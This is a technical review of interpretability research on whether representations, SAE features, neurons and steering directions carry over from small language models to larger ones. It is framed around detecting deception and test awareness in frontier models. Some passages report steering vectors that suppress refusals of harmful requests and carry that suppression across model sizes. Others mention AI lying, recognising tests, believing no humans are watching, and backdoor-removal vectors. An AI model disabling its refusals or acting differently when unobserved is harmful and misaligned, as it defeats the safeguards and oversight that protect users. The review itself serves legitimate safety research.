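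The number of inputs needed for a stable similarity score depends on the version of the measure. In comparisons of vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants of CKA stabilised by 10,000 images, while a variant that emphasises small distances needed 30,000.

Depth also biases the comparison. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer vision model with the 40-layer LLaMA-2-13B takes 960 comparisons, and comparing it with the 80-layer 70B version takes 1,920, so the larger model has twice as many chances to get a high score by luck.

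Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both biases by shuffling. They randomly reassign the rows of one table, so that the caption of a cat might line up with the picture of a bridge, and recompute the score. They do this 200 times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

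so a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. If the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and take the best shuffled pair, which puts the search itself into the baseline. Mutual nearest neighbours needs much less correction, because its chance score is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

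Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so it is hard to say which measure is best. As a sanity check, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of the same design from different random starting points and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while SVCCA found it at most 15.1% of the time and CCA 10.6%. This result is a large part of the case for CKA, but the case is weaker for language models because all the measures did reasonably well on transformers. The check also can't show whether a measure can detect small features, since the networks had the same design and task.

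*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) instead tests the measures against behaviour, on the principle that a good measure should respond to changes in the activations that affect what the model can do. The *ReSi* (2024) benchmark extends this approach to 24 measures and six tests on language, vision and graph networks. One test checks whether pairs of models with lower similarity scores also differ more in accuracy. Others use groups of models built to be alike or different. Gröger and colleagues note in a summary of such evaluations that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about the same models.

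### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used these measures to argue that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world. They define two representations as aligned if the same inputs are similar in both, so that "apple" is about as close to "orange" in a language model as a photo of an apple is to a photo of an orange in a vision model. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models trained on images and models trained on text learn the same statistical model of the world that produced both. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects, much as these models are trained only on images or text.

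In their main experiment, they ran 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia through vision models of several sizes and kinds, and the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They averaged each language model's activations over the tokens in a caption. For each pair of models, they then compared every example's ten nearest neighbours in one model with its ten nearest in the other, and kept the score from the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

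The highest alignment between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with most of the difference unexplained. They first tried CKA, but report that it showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They chose a nearest-neighbour measure partly because they thought the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, might not matter.

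"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. The first is generality, because the more tasks a model trains on, the fewer representations can support them all. The second is capacity, because a larger model is more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one. The third is a bias towards simplicity, which would stop large models from using their spare capacity for needlessly complicated solutions that differ from model to model. The paper also proves that in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one description, a learner trained to tell which observations occur close together ends up with the same similarities between events whether it learns from images or descriptions.

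If the hypothesis is true, frontier models should resemble each other, so a finding in one should carry over to another. The hypothesis gives less support for applying findings from small models to frontier models. Huh and colleagues write that "each weak model is weak in its own way", and they think a model with a million parameters might well detect dogs quite differently from one with a billion. On this view, a small model only approximates the shared representation, and how closely it resembles a frontier model depends on how capable it is.

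### What remains after correcting for chance

The trend could be an artefact, because in these model families the more capable models are also wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of language and vision models and calibrated every score. They then computed how strongly each measure tracked the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
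|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The global measures, which use the distances between all inputs, lose most of their trend, while the neighbour measure keeps its trend. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only small distances, and it showed no alignment after calibration. So the models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

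Coarse global agreement between models also survives calibration, although they disagree about exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also compared 204 pairs of models and varied how closely two models had to agree on distances. It measured both local alignment and global alignment, the latter by comparing a skeleton of links that connects all the inputs. With a loose requirement, both measures kept 83–86% of the alignment they showed with no requirement. As the requirement became stricter, both weakened, and significant global alignment became rarer than local. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order the possible criteria for alignment by strength. They find that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement on the strongest criterion, although the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

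Neighbour overlap is poor evidence about probes and steering vectors. For example, one model could arrange a hundred statements along a straight line from certainly false to certainly true, while another arranges them in the same order around almost a full circle. Nearly every statement would have the same neighbours in both models, so the score would be close to 1. But only the first model would have a single direction along which the statements run in order from false to true. Whether a linear probe works depends on this global arrangement, which neighbour overlap doesn't measure.

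### Finer neighbourhoods and newer models

Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set, and with so few candidates, two models may share a neighbour because no closer match is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) kept the original 1,024 queries but drew neighbours from up to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between a vision model and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photo of a car, for example, the vision model's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap remained stable when $k$ grew with the set, staying at 1% of it.

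The link between capability and alignment also depends on how many neighbours are compared. When Koepke and colleagues used a million captions, better language models no longer aligned better with vision models on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the agreement Gröger and colleagues found, and called local, is coarse. *Escaping Plato's Cave*, a 2025 paper on joining vision and language models, had already criticised most of the evidence as observational and coarse-grained.

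Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend predicted the alignment of newer models. They compared 55 language models and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest in the original study, on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted these models' alignment worse than guessing their average. The trend still partly held on two older measures of language modelling and common sense. The result was the same for models that had only been pretrained, so post-training doesn't explain the failure.

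In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and MMLU score was 0.46 on the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on long descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Calibration did not change the 0.66 correlation. Alignment also correlated with scores on a science exam (0.73), but not with scores on a test of mathematical word problems, which presumably depends less on knowing what the world looks like.

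These two results are compatible. Herbst and colleagues compared ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, which is the coarse setting in which Koepke and colleagues also find a trend. All of their experiments fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, so they don't show whether the trend continues in the largest open models, let alone frontier ones.

Training objective may affect how similar two models' representations are more than size does. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which models trained separately on images and on text provably learn the same representation up to a rotation. Its 109-million-parameter text encoder, trained with an objective other than next-token prediction, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size did. Most small and frontier language models, however, share the objective of next-token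 prediction.

### Two language models instead of words and pictures

Most of this debate is about whether text and images lead to the same representation. Agreement between two language models is more relevant to whether a result from a 7-billion-parameter language model holds in a much larger one, and it is far stronger than agreement between text and image models. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the candidate set to millions, overlap between models of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, including for the 3- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models. They also gave six language models from different families long descriptions of images and used RSA to compare how the models ordered the distances within each category of object, which gave scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Herbst and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of around 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and a text-embedding model at many early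 and middle layers, compared with a little over 0.3 for the best pairs of language and vision models.

This is the best support that similarity scores give to research on small models, but some of the agreement may be superficial. The models receive the same captions, and even an untrained network would probably put captions that share many words close together. The two OpenLLaMA models also differ in size by only a factor of about four.

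The shared part of a representation is also small. In Kornblith and colleagues' image networks, two networks shared about ten directions just before the output, matching the number of categories they had learned to distinguish. Herbst and colleagues compressed language models' activations from thousands of dimensions to about 100 and kept most of their alignment with vision. When Koepke and colleagues compared images with text, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA reached 0.75 when they kept only those three and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising as they added the other directions, so those directions weren't noise.

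These results show the same effect in real models as the worked example. The scores mostly reflect a few high-variance directions, and a model can keep a good deal of consistent information outside them. The scores don't measure whether the models share a direction for lying.

Averaging over tokens makes this worse. Huh and colleagues found no strong alignment when they used only a caption's last token, so they and later researchers averaged over the whole caption. But Marks and Tegmark's truth probe reads a single token, the full stop at the end of a statement. If a model computes something at only one token, averaging over a 500-word description dilutes it about 500-fold.

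Choosing better inputs can fix part of the problem. In the worked example, the missing feature was hard to notice because $a$ varied much more than $b$. If a researcher uses only the first two inputs, which have the same $a$, then $X$ varies only along $b$ and $Y$ doesn't vary at all, so the gap is obvious. For a language model, the researcher can use pairs of texts that differ in the concept and as little else as possible, such as true and false statements about the same cities, and read the activations at the token where the concept is clearest. But this requires labelled examples of the concept, and a researcher who has them can train a probe on each model and test directly whether both represent it.

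## Whether large and small models share individual features

A similarity score for a whole layer mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most. Researchers can instead compare two models one feature at a time, so that weak features count as much as strong ones. They can do this without labelled examples by looking for a feature in the other model that activates on the same inputs.

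### Matching features by when they activate

The features can come from an SAE, or they can be *neurons*, the individual units in the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Researchers run the same text through both models and record how strongly every feature activates on every token. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for feature $i$ in the first model and $b_j$ is the list for feature $j$ in the second, the match score of feature $i$ is its correlation with its best partner:

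$$\rho_i = \max_j \ \mathrm{corr}(a_i, b_j)$$

Both models have to split text into the same tokens, or their lists of activations don't line up. This is one reason comparisons tend to stay within a model family.

When each feature in one model is matched to the most correlated of thousands in another, the best match can look similar by chance. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Gemma models using 22,500 tokens of web text and SAEs with 16,384 features each. If every feature activated on three of those tokens at random, each feature in the first model would share a token with six or seven features in the second, and its correlation with each of them would be about 0.33. More text solves this problem, because with a million tokens and equally rare features, the best chance correlation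 would typically be below 0.02.

Every feature also gets a partner, even if the other model has nothing like it. These forced pairs lower the similarity score for a whole dictionary, so Lan and colleagues discarded many of them. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. This filtering is reasonable for testing whether the models share any features, but a high score then applies only to the fifth of the dictionary that already looked alike.

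To check that the pairing matters, researchers shuffle the matched features and recompute the score. Shuffling doesn't repeat the search or the filtering, so it can't show how much agreement those steps create. A stricter baseline runs the whole procedure on an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

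### From universal neurons to shared SAE features

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for *universal neurons*, which have counterparts across models, by comparing GPT-2 models that started training from different random weights. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found counterparts for only 1–5% of neurons. The compared models were the same size, and even the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters. If so few neurons recur when only the random seed changes, a particular neuron is unlikely to reappear in a model a hundred times larger.

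SAE features recur more often. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has a different design that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models, then matched the features on a million tokens. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. When they matched neurons instead, they found almost no similarity. They also repeated the SAE comparison with fewer differences between the two sides:

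| What differs between the two sides | Average match score |
|---|---|
| The SAE's random seed | 0.81 |
| The SAE and the model's random seed | 0.76 |
| The SAE, the model's training run and its design | 0.74 |

The scores fall short of 1 mostly because of the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same model already score 0.19 below 1, and comparing SAEs from two different kinds of model lowers the score by only another 0.07.

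Simple features match more closely across models than complex ones, a difference the average score doesn't show. Wang and colleagues found that features with match scores near 1 usually respond to a single token, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark. Features that respond to a theme across varied contexts mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The drop for complex features was smaller between two SAEs on the same model, so some of it probably comes from real differences between models. A feature for deception would be complex. The near-perfect matches are also the least informative, because SAEs tend to find single-token features even in untrained transformers, as Heap and colleagues showed in 2025.

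Mamba and Pythia differ in size by a factor of only about 1.2, so the study is evidence about the effect of architecture rather than size. It also supports comparing layers by relative depth. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and the match for a feature in Pythia's layer 4, for example, was most likely to be around Mamba's layer 8.

Lan and colleagues compared models across a somewhat wider range of sizes, up to Gemma-2-2B against Gemma-2-9B, a ratio of about 4.5. They tested whether paired features are also arranged alike. Each SAE feature has a direction, its column of $W_d$. If the arrangements match and the features for Monday and Tuesday have similar directions in one model, their partners should have similar directions in the other. Lan and colleagues measured this with SVCCA and RSA, using features in place of inputs.

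Layer 11 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layer 21 of the 9-billion-parameter model had an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. Their RSA score was only 0.195, against 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. A linear map can therefore align the two sets of directions fairly well, although the distances between features agree only weakly. The linear map matters more for moving a steering vector from one model to another.

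Lan and colleagues also ran the stricter baseline, on Pythia-70M. They compared its SAEs with SAEs trained on a copy whose weights were random except in the embedding layer, and the similarity nearly disappeared. About 1% of pairs passed the filters. This should be compared with the 2–4% that passed when both models were trained and the SAEs had seen equally little text, rather than with the usual 20%. The arrangement of features therefore seems to reflect what the models learned, not just the statistics of the text.

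SAE quality limits what these comparisons can show about the effect of model size. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70M from different random seeds had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 at matching layers, compared with 1 for an SAE compared with itself. A feature from a small model might seem to have no match in a large one only because the large model's SAE missed it.

Lan and colleagues then compared groups of features by topic, in one middle layer of each model:

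| Topic | Pythia-70M and 160M | Shuffled | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Emotion features matched well in both pairs of models. Country features matched second best in Pythia, but in Gemma their match was not statistically significantly better than that of shuffled feature pairs. Some of the groups are small (the Gemma comparison has 21 country features), so the ranking of topics isn't reliable. None of these topics is closely related to lying or recognising a test.

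A *crosscoder* does away with the search for partners. It is an SAE that trains on two models at once and has a single list of features for both:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + c), \qquad h_A \approx D_A f, \quad h_B \approx D_B f$$

Every feature has one column in $D_A$ and one in $D_B$. If its column in $D_B$ is close to zero, only model A has the feature. The two models can have different widths, so the method is suitable for comparing models of different sizes.

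Crosscoders can also overstate how many features two models share. Training penalises active features, and one shared feature incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, so training favours merging features that usually activate together. Suppose a small model has a feature for exam questions and a large one has a feature for "I am being tested". The two would activate together on a lot of text, and a crosscoder might treat them as one, although only the second would be useful for detecting evaluation awareness.

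### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers went from training SAEs on a tiny model to training them on a commercial one in about a year. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found over 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. A grader scored features and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the grader couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

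In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes their results before testing them. Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and more abstract ones, such as "sycophantic praise". Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Templeton and colleagues could also change Sonnet's output by changing a feature's value. When they set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum value, Sonnet's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

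The method worked on a far larger model, but it took much more compute. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, thousands of times as many as the one for the one-layer model, and was trained only on activations from the middle of Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues still thought a complete set would have orders of magnitude more features. Finding a deception feature with such an SAE is therefore evidence that the model has one, but the SAE could easily miss a feature that exists, so not finding one is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

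Features also split as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature with an SAE of 1 million features, two with 4 million and eleven with 34 million. This is a problem for one-to-one matching. Suppose each feature is either on or off and rarely on, and the eleven features divide the single feature's tokens equally. The single feature's correlation with each of the eleven is then only about $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$, which looks like a poor match, although the eleven together reproduce it exactly. If larger models need larger dictionaries, matching features one by one will underestimate what the larger models share with small ones.

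Ronge and colleagues had no access to Sonnet's activations. They tested the claims on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. To apply their results to Sonnet, they had to assume that different models learn similar features, so their criticism of work on a large model also relies on extrapolating from a small one.

They reproduced the basic results. One feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it responded more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. When they amplified it, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. They also found working features for more abstract concepts, including regret and hypothetical statements. As in Anthropic's work, the middle layers were the most useful. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering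 in late layers had little effect.

Other features didn't match their descriptions. One labelled "references to coffee" activated on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, labelled as being about wine and coffee, activated on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

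Similar descriptions didn't imply similar behaviour. Layer 18 had five coffee features, and Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words to fit each description. The intended feature was the one that responded most on only two of the five lists. The effect of steering strength was also hard to predict. Weakly steering a tennis feature changed the favourite sport Llama named from baseball to soccer, and getting tennis took twice the strength.

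Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that these failures occur but not how often. Some are labelling errors. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote each feature's description from text that activated it, and a feature for "coff" can be consistent even if its label is wrong. Sonnet's largest SAE also had about a thousand times as many features as each of Llama's, so the Sonnet and Llama SAEs may not have the same faults. But anyone who plans to use a feature in a safety monitor, for a model of any size, should test what the feature responds to and what it changes instead of trusting its label.

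### Whether single neurons were readable all along

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents this as the standard view. A month earlier, Cammarata had argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rests on a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence.

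Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training also "do it yourself". Cammarata considers this a single concept that branched out, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

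Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more detailed measurements on a medium-sized model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token, because it selects a few groups of neurons, called experts, each time. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the 92.2% of these neurons with the weakest activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

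Within weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which was published pseudonymously, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on for the error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The same pattern appeared in three other families, so researchers have more neurons to read for each token in larger models, even though those neurons are a smaller share of the total.

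The same authors found that the 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched, and when its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The sweep measured only how many neurons a model needs and did not test whether each has a single function, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90% estimate.

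A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

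In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied practical uses of neurons in open-weight models. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without any training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. None of this work covers a closed frontier model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to the labs' unpublished designs, but expects at least some to carry over.

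If Cammarata is right, a belief based on a few early networks shaped years of research on much larger ones, and those early networks were misleading because of their design rather than their size. One of them was InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved its design without changing its size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. On this account, a small model with a modern design is a better guide to frontier models than an old one of the same size. The evidence from language models is less clear because Qwen3-32B and the one-layer model, whose median score was 0, differ in size, design and the tools researchers used to grade them.

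Readable neurons wouldn't remove interference from the residual stream, where most probes and steering vectors operate. According to inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron represents a single concept. A probe on the residual stream could still confuse two concepts that are represented by separate neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces computations through the neurons directly and finds that neurons are as sparse a basis for this as SAE features.

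Models can also all have interpretable neurons without having the same ones. In Cammarata's image networks, a smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If two models of the same size can also divide up a concept differently, that would help explain why Gurnee and colleagues found so few universal neurons. A researcher who finds one neuron for deception in a small model might have to look for several narrower ones in a frontier model, perhaps one for bluffing in games and another for hiding a mistake from the user.

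## Moving a direction from a small model into a larger one

Two features that activate on the same text may still do different things in their models. A more direct test is to take a direction from a small model, translate it into a larger model's activation space, and see whether it detects or changes the same behaviour there.

### Fitting the map

Researchers run the same text through both models and record the small model's activation $h^S$ and the large model's activation $h^L$, each at a chosen layer. They then find the matrix $A$ and offset $p$ that predict one from the other with the least squared error:

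$$h^{L} \approx A h^{S} + p$$

An *affine map*, $h^{L} \approx A h^{S} + p$, predicts the large model's activations $h^{L}$ from the small model's activations $h^{S}$. Adding a steering vector $v$ to $h^{S}$ changes the prediction by $Av$, because $p$ cancels, so $Av$ is the vector to add in the large model. A probe needs a second map, $h^{S} \approx B h^{L} + q$, from the large model's activations to the small model's. Applying the small model's probe $w$ to the mapped activations gives the same scores, up to a constant, as applying $B^{\top} w$ directly in the large model.

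Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, score a carried direction by its *recovery*:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the share of requests the model refuses. $E_0$ is its value without steering, and $E_{\text{own}}$ is its value when steering with a direction built in the large model itself.

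A high recovery is weak evidence of transfer without a control. Suppose a large model refuses 90% of harmful requests, its own vector cuts that to 10%, and the vector carried over from the small model cuts it to 30%. Recovery is 0.75, because the carried vector cuts refusals by 60 points and the model's own vector cuts them by 80. But if a random vector of the same length cuts refusals to 35%, most of the carried vector's effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the vector's direction.

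Recovery is also unreliable when the model's own vector barely works. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal in which success rates were 71.0% with carried vectors, 68.0% with the models' own vectors and 65.7% at baseline. Recovery was therefore 2.3, but the carried vectors' advantage wasn't statistically significant.

### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such a map exists whenever two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data. Formally, an affine map between some layer in each model satisfies $h^L \approx A h^S + p$ for all inputs with the same coverage as the training data. They deliberately leave "≈" undefined, so the hypothesis can't be refuted until someone specifies how much error is too much.

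Their argument is that both models draw on one universal set of features. Write $u$ for an input's position in that larger space, and suppose each model stores a linear compression of it:

$$h^S = P_S u + b_S, \qquad h^L = P_L u + b_L$$

Then $A = P_L P_S^{+}$, where $P_S^{+}$ undoes the small model's compression as far as possible. It can't restore what the small model dropped.

Bello and colleagues fitted maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens, adding chat data for the chat versions. They built a refusal vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4.1 judge the steered models' replies to harmful requests. The vector carried from 2B to 9B reduced refusals about as much as the 9B model's own vector, and a vector carried from 9B to 2B also worked. They averaged over only 15 replies at each steering strength.

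Bello and colleagues also tested 13 multiple-choice tasks about traits such as narcissism. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other, first with its own vector and then with the carried one. The average correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73, for a preference for short-term reward, to 0.98, for the belief that no humans are watching. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model answered the same questions both times and its scores would correlate to some extent even if the carried vector did nothing. The researchers ran no random-vector control to measure that baseline correlation.

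Some details of the method could also have affected the results. Their formula for the carried vector, $Av + p$, adds the same offset for every behaviour. Although they meant to match layers by relative depth, their listed settings pair layer 20 of 26 with layer 20 of 42. Any one-to-one pairing may also lose information. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that each layer was best predicted from a band of neighbouring layers in the other model.

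Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, give a better idea of how loose the "≈" is. They ran text through the first 20 layers of Gemma-2-2B, mapped the result into layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B and ran the larger model's remaining layers. The combination predicted text worse than either model alone, even though both come from the same family. Its prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model. In the other direction, from 9B to 2B, the loss was 2.73.

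Chen and colleagues also transferred vectors that make a model reply in another language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

### The text used to fit the map

Oozeer and colleagues' *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a nonlinear network to map between models, trained it on the same data as the steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

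Armstrong and colleagues varied the map's training text across 110 ordered pairs of models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They carried a refusal direction and a "correctness" direction, which scores candidate answers to questions from a science exam (ARC) and a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives average recovery:

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
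|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions was enough to recover 102%.

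The arithmetic of *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that penalises large entries in $A$ with a weight $\lambda$, shows why. If the training activations have total squared variation $s$ along a main axis, the map keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of any vector's component along that axis. Suppose half of a refusal direction lies on an axis with $s = 100\lambda$, because ordinary questions vary along it, and half on an axis with $s = 0.1\lambda$, because only harmful requests vary along it. The map keeps 99% of the first component and 9% of the second, so the carried vector loses nearly everything specific to harmful requests. Armstrong and colleagues' *coverage score* is the length of the remaining vector divided by the original length, which is 0.70 here. In their refusal experiments, recovery averaged 4% when the score was below 0.8 and 99% when it was at least 0.95.

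Armstrong and colleagues take the successful transfer of refusal as evidence that the models share a mechanism, but the 102% figure may follow largely from how they fitted the map. If the small model separates harmful from harmless prompts linearly, a least-squares map fitted on both will send each group's average activation in the small model close to that group's average in the large model. The mapped difference of means is then nearly the large model's own. This requires both models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but not to use that distinction in the same way. The 54% from the map fitted on ordinary questions is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because they didn't add harmful requests to that map's training text.

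Transferring a refusal direction also saves no work, because the same 32 prompts can be used to find a direction in the larger model that works about as well. Transferring the correctness direction is more useful because its labels come from the source model. On ARC, it helped about as much as having 25 labelled questions for the target model.

### Into models of 70 billion parameters and more

Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery when the map's training text included harmful and harmless prompts. Recovery didn't depend on the size gap. The caveat about fitting the map on the task's own prompts applies here too.

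*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) moved a direction that makes a reasoning model check its work less into even larger models. Vitenko built the direction in Qwen3-1.7B and mapped it into Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, choosing the strength separately for each. On 400 maths problems, it shortened the output by 30% in the small model and by 32%, 30% and 35% in the larger ones. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output 3–7% longer.

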